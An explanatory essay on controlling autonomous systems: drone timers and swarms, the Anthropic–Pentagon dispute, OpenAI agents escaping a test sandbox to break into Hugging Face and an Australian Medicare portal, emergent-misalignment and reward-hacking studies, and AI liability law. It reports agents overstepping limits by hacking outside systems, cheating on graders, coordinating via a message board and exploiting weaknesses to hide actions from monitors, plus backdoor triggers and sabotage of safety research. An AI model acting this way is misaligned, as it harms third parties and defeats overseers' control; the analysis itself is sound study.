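A drone that flies its last few seconds alone is not very different from an artillery shell, which nobody can recall either. The danger grows with the time it spends out of contact, and grows much more if it can choose a new target. A drone that flies at speed $v$ for a time $t$ could reach any point in an area of

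$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

A drone flying at 20 metres a second with 15 minutes of battery left could end up anywhere within 18 kilometres, an area of about 1,000 square kilometres. If a timer ends its search after three minutes, the area is about 41 square kilometres. A short time limit is a powerful restriction because a fifth of the time gives a twenty-fifth of the area. A timer also keeps working when the radio is jammed. Limits on area are less dependable then, because the enemy may also jam or fake the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position.

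The designer still has to decide what the drone does when the time runs out. It could crash, but it is carrying explosives and may be over a village. It could fly home if it can navigate there. It could also disarm its warhead and land, which is the closest option to a safe state, but then whoever reaches the drone first can take it.

Armies also object to making drones shut down whenever they lose contact, because an enemy could then disable the whole fleet by jamming it. The American directive reflects this worry, since it counts jamming as a cause of weapon failure. It requires a jammed drone to break off if it cannot finish its task within the intended time and area, but otherwise does not require that anyone be able to call it back.

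Jamming does not always force a choice between a useless drone and one that nobody can stop, because a cable can replace the radio link. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them, and jammers cannot affect the signal inside it. However, the fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

### Swarms

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with each other without a pilot for each one. Individual machines can be very hard to predict even when the swarm as a whole is not.

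Suppose a swarm of drones has to search 100 blocks of land, and the drones make 500 visits, choosing a block at random each time. Nobody can predict where each drone will be. But the chance that the swarm misses any particular block is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, so its commander can expect it to search more than 99 of the blocks. The random movement is also useful militarily, because an enemy cannot predict it either. If the drones only take photographs, a rule requiring someone to predict each drone's path would ban a useful swarm without protecting anybody.

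If the drones are armed, their individual behaviour matters again, because predicting that the swarm will destroy most of the tanks does not rule out one drone attacking an ambulance. If that drone mistakes the ambulance for a missile launcher and shares that error with the rest, they may all attack it, much as the Patriot batteries in 2003 reinforced each other's false detection of a missile.

Stopping a swarm is also harder than stopping one machine. If each of 200 drones has a 99 per cent chance of receiving the order to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all of them receive it is about 13 per cent. On average, two would keep flying. Jamming would make this worse, since it could cut off a whole group at once.

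### Deciding before launch

If nobody can reliably intervene during an attack, people have to make the important decisions beforehand. In 2023, the philosopher Kate Devitt proposed that commanders do this with an "advance control directive". She took the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. Before an attack, while there is time to think, a commander would decide what an autonomous weapon may do and in what circumstances, and would take responsibility for authorising it.

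A directive for a tank-hunting drone might permit attacks only on tanks inside a marked valley during the next 20 minutes, and only if scouts had found no civilians there that morning. This is more specific than the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens suggest. It also creates a record, so if the drone attacks a tractor, investigators can ask whether the commander had good reason to believe the drone could tell a tractor from a tank.

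The standard objection to relying on earlier human decisions is that circumstances change. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier human input cannot replace control while the weapon is in use, and that armies may need to run autonomous weapons at human speed. Advance medical directives have the same weakness, because a woman who refused a treatment ten years ago may not have known how much it would improve. In war, circumstances can change within ten minutes. Refugees may enter a valley after scouts have left, and a drone that can recognise only tanks will not stop for them.

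An advance directive is easier to defend if it expires soon and little can change before then. A directive covering twenty minutes over an empty valley is defensible, but an equally detailed one covering two days over a town is not. The commander should also be able to cancel a directive for as long as the link to the drone works. If she sees the refugees while she can still call the drone back, the directive does not excuse her for ignoring them.

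### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, refused to let the Pentagon use its language model Claude for fully autonomous weapons. The company was negotiating a $200 million contract and wanted to keep safeguards against that use and against the use of Claude for surveillance of Americans. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor.

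TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic justified its position on weapons by saying current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose" and argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. In February, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's government business.

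Courts have since reached different conclusions. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation and said that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude". In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that its motives were irrelevant to the legal question. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

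Anthropic and the Pentagon were both worried about predictability. Anthropic did not trust the model to behave acceptably when it chose whom to kill, while the Pentagon feared that it might stop working if Anthropic disapproved of the task. A commander in the middle of an operation has good reason to fear that someone else could switch the model off.

The Pentagon's argument is strongest on who should make military policy. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and a different company might use the same power to impose much worse restrictions. But a standard of "any lawful purpose" does not resolve Anthropic's worry about reliability, because the law of war permits many weapons that a particular model would be too unreliable to control. The maker may also know more than the buyer about how its model fails.

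Anthropic could have sold Claude with a warning and left the decision to the Pentagon. On Sparrow's account, that would have passed the responsibility to whoever sent the weapon into battle. But the warning would not have made the model more reliable, and a supplier who expects a buyer to ignore its warning can foresee the deaths that may follow. The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems. If the Pentagon wants another company's model to choose targets, it will have to find out for itself whether that model is reliable enough.

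## OpenAI's agents in 2026: a working switch and late knowledge

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into an Australian government website and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Each agent was a language model working on its own, sometimes for hours. OpenAI could halt its agents at any time without hurting anyone, because no patient or soldier depended on a test. But for weeks, the people who could have stopped the agents did not know they needed to.

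### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet. OpenAI also turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do without them.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that were stuck on difficult tasks escaped the sandbox and looked for the answers at Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took passwords and some internal data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

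Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the right answers, which they had got by cheating. They carried on because they expected the grading program to check how they had found the answers. The program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

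### The Medicare portal

On 18 June another OpenAI agent had broken into a government website while doing a much more ordinary job, looking up statistics on medical spending in Australia. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called this "a benign task", The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reports. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked the agent from getting some information, the agent got around the block, opened non-public files and wrote files to the portal's server.

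OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the company as saying that the agent reached "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". Marles considered the incident very serious but its impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. Staff had logged it by 12 August, according to documents tabled on 23 November and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 September the company emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

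### What OpenAI knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | One internal team noticed |
| 18 June | Opened non-public Medicare files | Did not know |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
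| 5–7 July | Had overloaded a server until it failed | Took the server offline, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not know |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own network | Investigated a new alert, linked the agents to Hugging Face and stopped the test |
| By 12 August | | Found the Medicare breach |
| 10 September | | Told Services Australia |

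OpenAI interrupted the tests before the attack. But the managers who handled the server failure in July did not know about the messages another team had seen in May, or did not understand their importance. They repaired the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Wiener's question about whether the danger point has come is harder to answer when several teams each have only part of the evidence.

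The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week by the time OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July. Stopping the test protected OpenAI's own network, where the agents were still active. OpenAI took until 29 July to find and shut down every running copy of the research model. In August it was still building tools that could halt all tests of a given type at once.

In the Medicare case, there was nothing left to stop by August. Services Australia could have switched off its own portal and repaired it, but for 29 days after OpenAI's staff logged the breach, the agency did not know it needed to. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

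OpenAI has since changed its rule for uncertain cases. In June its staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now, when a monitoring program raises one of its most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The new rule makes sense because a mistaken stop costs little. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Suppose that stopping a test by mistake wastes $10,000 and that stopping it in time prevents an attack. At the lower estimate, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if at least one in 400 is real.

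OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made that estimate after studying this attack in detail, so the monitoring may do less well against a different one.

### Same model, different conduct

OpenAI could not predict which security flaws its agents would find, and it ran the test to find out. This epistemic unpredictability would have been harmless if the agents had attacked only the software they were supposed to attack. They were also morally unpredictable, because OpenAI could not tell whether an agent that got stuck would give up, cheat or break into another company.

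Agents in the same test behaved differently. One called the others' activity "clearly unethical" and took no part. Another said the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead. A third paused because it was not supposed to harm real systems, but resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the incident independently and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents using the message board had joined the attack. The uncertainty about whether a given agent in this group would join is 0.98 bits on the entropy measure applied earlier to the music-playing machines, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. The 1,200 are not a representative sample of OpenAI's agents, since they had all found the board, and some of the other 500 may never have had the chance to join. But nobody could have told in advance from the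 agents' design which of them would join.

### Trained on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment suggesting that a model's conduct is difficult to predict from what it was trained to do. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or how to treat people.

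The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. To find out what caused it, they trained other copies of the model on slightly different examples and asked them the same questions.

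| Further training | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Insecure code, flaw not mentioned | about 20% |
| Secure code | almost none |
| Insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | almost none |
| Insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase; questions asked without the phrase | under 0.1% |
| The same model; questions asked with the phrase | about 50% |

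The most informative comparison is with the security class, where the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for it. The effect nearly vanished, so bad code alone does not explain it. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant harms the person it is supposed to be helping.

Testers who did not know the trigger phrase could ask the model hundreds of questions and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

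The 20 per cent figure comes from questions the researchers selected. On a broader set they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. Training data other than code can also cause the effect. Edward Turner and colleagues later trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and got harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40 per cent of the time. Researchers at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely restore a model's behaviour, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

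An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 comes closer to what happened in July. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked and earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when working as an agent. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though it still cheated.

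OpenAI found that its research model had also earned rewards for cheating during training, and that it tried to probe its surroundings more often as training went on. Nobody has shown that the Hugging Face attack was a case of emergent misalignment. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI rewarded the model for getting answers in forbidden ways, and the model then used a more damaging one.

### Was it the test or the model?

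On another view, the fault lay with the test rather than the models. Most of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those 198 may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI had given the agents a lot of time, no acceptable way to give up and few of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. When it later ran the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack outside systems dropped more than a hundredfold.

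Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also emphasises the design of the system around the models.

This view explains much of what happened in July, but not all of it, because some agents in the same badly designed test refused to join in. It also fits the Medicare breach poorly, because that agent was not taking a hacking test. It was trying to get some statistics, and when a website refused its request, it broke in. Ordinary users will give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and websites commonly refuse requests.

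Blaming the test does not excuse OpenAI either, because OpenAI chose the tasks, removed the safeguards and did not run its monitors on these tests. The company blames both the models and the set-up, which seems right.

### Pausing and withholding

OpenAI responded to these events partly by pausing reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the stage at which the research model had learned to cheat. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though eight days later it described the pause as part of its response to the attack. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. That run restarted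 on 28 August.

Three weeks later, on 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The August repairs had not prevented another escape, but this time the company apparently noticed within a day.

Both pauses have ended. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and lets them practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The rules of Go gave AlphaGo no dangerous action to take, and OpenAI is trying to restrict its agents in the same way. This is much harder with agents that are good at finding gaps.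 When OpenAI set teams of agents to test the new arrangements, the agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI had to make further repairs before training could resume.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found more weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

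The company treated GPT-6.1 Astra differently. It had planned to release the model to the public in October, but on 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Someone has to notice what an agent is doing to stop it in time, but OpenAI can withhold a model knowing only that it oversteps too often. If a model exceeds its permissions in one task out of 1,000 and customers would give it a million tasks a day, OpenAI should expect about 1,000 violations a day. Safeguards that cut the rate a hundredfold would still leave ten. The people deciding whether to withhold the model also have weeks to decide, while the staff who answer an alert have half an hour.

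Withholding a model deprives people of whatever good it would have done, and it does not protect anyone from harm during testing. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released, and the model that broke into the Medicare portal had not been released either. For models like these, the important decision comes before release, when the company chooses what they can reach during training and testing. A pause can help with that decision if the company uses the time to find out what went wrong. OpenAI had done this on a small scale with another model trained for long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a few employees saw the model fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company suspended access and used those failures to design new tests.

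### Who said sorry, and for what

OpenAI wrote in August that the Hugging Face attack "should never have occurred" and that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

In late September OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach and promised an Australian task force to prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On 6 October Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said. "We are sorry." The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined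 to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed telling the government because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to share even partial information.

Kwon was most specific about the late warning, and he called the breach accidental, which it was in the sense that nobody at OpenAI intended it. But one of the company's teams had seen agents get round restrictions in late May, about three weeks before the agent entered the Medicare portal. OpenAI therefore had some reason to expect this kind of wrong, even though it could not have predicted which website would be involved. It is harder to say whether any individual met the knowledge condition. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June could have stopped it and knew about the message board, but they may not have known how much it mattered. It would be unfair to put most of the blame on them, because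 their managers had not given them clear rules about when to stop a test.

By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records, with help from its own models, to find out what else the agents had done.

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government ordered a rapid review and a forensic investigation, which was also to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

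On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish its findings. He announced that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review itself recommended only that the government "consider" a mandatory reporting scheme, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

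The review also proposed considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply to a company that develops a harmful model and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty over Medicare. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

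## Liability for harm that nobody foresaw

The offence that Australia's review proposed would depend on whether a company took reasonable steps. Negligence, the usual basis on which injured people sue for compensation, also depends on this. California's version of the rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

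Courts judge care by foreseeability, meaning what a careful person in the defendant's position would have expected. This works well for a machine that doesn't change after it is sold, because its maker can test the same machine the customer will use. A machine that keeps learning may develop dangerous behavior after the last test, and its maker may then be able to say truthfully that no careful person would have expected it.

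A defendant can be liable without foreseeing every detail of an accident. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. An eight-year-old boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him severely. Although the explosion was unexpected, the House of Lords held the employer liable because burns were foreseeable. Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner*, the Court of Appeal found the defendant not liable. A cover had slipped into a bath of molten chemicals, which erupted because of a reaction nobody knew about. A splash was foreseeable, but the judges thought an eruption was a different kind of accident.

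Liability therefore depends a lot on how broadly a judge describes the harm. The maker of a drug pump can foresee that it might give somebody too much, but she may not be able to foresee the strange thing it learned that made it do so.

### One update under two rules

Suppose a hospital pump gives patients morphine after surgery and adjusts the flow to their breathing and movement. The maker sends out an update that lets each pump keep learning from the patients it treats. One pump learns that patients who breathe slowly rarely complain of pain, and begins to treat slow breathing as a sign that the dose is right. But slow breathing is also a sign of a morphine overdose. The pump gives a woman recovering from a hip operation far too much morphine, and she suffers brain damage.

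If she sues for negligence, the court has to decide whether the maker was careless. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in 1947, on which it is careless to leave out a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the injury without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Say that a fixed ceiling on the hourly dose would have cost $100,000 for all the pumps together, and that her injury is a loss of $2 million. If a careful maker would have put the chance of such an injury at 1 per cent, $P \times L$ is $20,000, and leaving out the ceiling was not careless. At 10 per cent it is $200,000, and it was.

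The formula uses the probability that a careful maker would have estimated at the time. The maker can therefore win even if the true chance was 50 per cent, as long as its tests were reasonable and showed no sign of this. The excuse is weaker when the precaution is cheap, since a ceiling costing $10,000 would have been worth fitting even if the estimated chance was 1 per cent. A real court might also follow *Hughes* and decide that an overdose is the same kind of harm however the pump came to give it.

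Under strict liability, the court examines the product rather than the maker's conduct. The EU's new rules, for example, treat a product as defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect. A morphine pump that treats signs of an overdose as signs of comfort fails that test, so the maker must compensate a patient harmed by the pump unless it can prove one of a short list of defences.

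| Could the maker have found the fault? | Negligence | The EU's strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with a test that careful makers run | Pays | Pays |
| Yes, but only with a far longer trial than careful makers run | Does not pay | Pays |
| No, not with any test known to science | Does not pay | Does not pay, unless the country has removed this defence |

The rules differ most in the middle row, where the maker took all reasonable care but the woman still suffered a brain injury.

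### The excuse California removed

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not use the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts reports that some developers had tried this defence, and calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

California's limit on defences is narrow. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and show that someone else was partly at fault. The California Legislature's *AB 316* notes that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence would remain available.

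In California, the maker of the morphine pump can no longer defend itself by blaming the pump. A similar defence works when the other party is human. If a gardener leaves a spade outside and a burglar uses it to smash a neighbour's window, the burglar has to pay and the gardener usually does not. California has in effect rejected Alaieri and Vellino's idea that responsibility moves from the makers to the machine, at least for lawsuits.

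But the maker can still argue that no careful company would have foreseen what the pump learned, and in a negligence case that may be enough to win. AB 316 will therefore help most against defendants who knew of a risk and blamed the machine anyway, and it does little for someone whose injury was unforeseeable. Someone injured this way could try suing under California's much older rule of strict liability for defective products, but might first have to persuade the court that software is a product.

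### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles that question by listing software as a product. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.) The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive covers software even when a company supplies it as an online service, but not free open-source software developed outside any business.

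A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn" after sale. The maker of the morphine pump therefore cannot treat what the pump learned after sale as separate from the product it sold.

The directive also restricts a defence from the 1985 rules, which let a maker escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. The defence no longer applies if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the product is still within the maker's control. Being able to send updates counts as control. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) interprets this as covering defects that an AI system acquires through continuous learning. According to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government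 explained the reason for the rule when it introduced its own bill, saying that makers who can update a product can still prevent faults after selling it. This test is much like the control condition for blame, but it determines who must pay compensation.

A maker might respond by selling pumps that learn but cannot receive updates. Having given up control, it could try the old defence again. The injured woman could reply that a pump able to learn such a dangerous habit was already defective when it was sold. Her argument seems better, since accepting the maker's would reward companies for making their machines impossible to repair.

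She would still have to prove the defect, and she cannot tell what a neural network has learned by looking at its weights. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the pump was defective if the maker does not. It must also presume a defect if the pump obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

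The company's best remaining defence is that the defect was undiscoverable given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Suppose the pump's update causes an overdose in one treatment out of 10,000. About 30,000 realistic trials would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one overdose. A court might accept, as an excuse in negligence, that a careful company would not have run so many trials, but the company would find it hard to claim that science had no way to discover the defect. The defence is more plausible if the fault depends on something that nobody knew how to simulate, such as patients of a kind that no hospital had yet treated. Courts will have to decide how much of what a machine learns after sale counts as undiscoverable in this sense.

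Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. The executive in Matthias's example could not claim for the meeting he missed because the lift kept him waiting. A company like Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in by another company's agents.

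### How many countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. Eversheds Sutherland still listed Lithuania as unfinished in November, but Reed Smith gives the number of the act that Lithuania's parliament passed in June.

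Germany is the fourth country, and it published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will also be able to demand evidence from outsiders such as suppliers and safety regulators, which could help a patient whose pump runs on software from another company.

A directive binds governments and usually gives nobody a direct claim against a company, so people injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its old law for a while. National laws will also differ on whether makers can escape liability by showing that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland will go on denying them that defence and Hungary restricts it for medicines, but Germany keeps it for nearly everything. The woman might therefore win in Helsinki but lose in Berlin if nobody could have foreseen what the pump learned. Britain has not changed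 its law yet, though its Law Commission proposed in October to bring software and AI under strict liability. The Commission does not expect to finish its report until late 2027.

### Whose fault is an unpressed button?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much. These further requirements address the first condition for a useful stop, which is that someone notices the danger.

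The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to start for many systems in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Under the product liability directive, a third party's mistake, such as failing to press a stop button, does not reduce what the maker owes the injured person. Suppose the morphine pump had such a button, a nurse ignored a warning about the woman's breathing, and a court would put 40 per cent of the blame on the hospital. If the woman's losses are €1 million, she can collect the full amount from the maker. The maker can then try to recover €400,000 from the hospital if national law allows it.

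A court may reduce or refuse compensation to an injured person who controlled the off switch if her own fault contributed to the injury. An insulin pump's wearer who was awake, understood an alarm and chose to ignore it could lose part of her claim, but a wearer who slept through it has done nothing wrong. The maker cannot escape liability by stating in its terms of sale that the user accepts all risk, because a contract cannot limit its liability to the injured person.

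In California, the stop button is more useful to the pump's maker. AB 316 lets defendants present evidence of anyone else's fault, so the maker could blame the nurse for not pressing the button, and her hospital could reply that she had twelve patients and forty alarms that night. A jury may understand an unpressed button more easily than a badly designed update. The nurse could then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure she had little control over, and her hospital could have to pay damages.

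Once Article 14 applies, however, a bad stop button could increase a European maker's liability, even if the maker added it only to make the user look responsible. The court must presume that a high-risk system was defective if it lacks the stop that the law requires and that requirement was meant to prevent the injury that occurred.

### Makers who accept liability in advance

Some companies have offered to take on liability before anyone sues. IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first medical AI system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Its inventor, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, argued that the maker should be liable for such a system's errors when clinics use it as intended, and his company took out malpractice insurance.

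This is fair to family doctors, who use the system because they can't read the photographs themselves. The company could also estimate the liability it was accepting. In the trial behind the authorisation, the system detected about 87 per cent of people with the disease and cleared about 90 per cent of those without it. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with the disease, it would miss about 26 and wrongly flag about 80. Accepting liability does not necessarily mean compensating all 26, because a miss within the published error rate does not prove that the system was defective. The version that the FDA authorised also did not keep learning in use, so its error rate could not drift as the morphine pump's did.

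Utah's experiment with the company Doctronic involves more unknowns. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has handled requests to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start or change a treatment, or to renew prescriptions for controlled drugs. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

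Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), injured patients keep all their legal remedies against Doctronic, which must also cover any claims against the state agencies involved. The licensing authority promises not to discipline doctors merely because their names appear on prescription renewals that the AI authorised. That is reasonable, since these doctors never deal with the patient, but it makes the name on the prescription close to meaningless.

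IT Brief UK reports that Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI. "Whether it's caused by the AI or not - we will take the risk," its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said. This resembles Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit, backed by an insurer. But a patient probably could not enforce a remark to a journalist. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* also notes that the law on liability for AI's part in medical decisions is still unsettled.

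Insurance for software also has to cover repeats of the same mistake. If Doctronic's AI overlooked a dangerous drug combination in one renewal out of 500, 10,000 renewals would include 20 such mistakes. At $500,000 each, the claims could come to $10 million, and a policy with a $5 million limit would cover half of that. The company's promise to take the risk would then depend on whether its other assets could pay the rest.

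Doctors still check the AI's prescription renewals before they go to the pharmacy. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the plan was for a physician to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI would act alone and doctors would review a random sample of about 10 per cent. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 1,000, doctors checking 250 would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing no such mistake.

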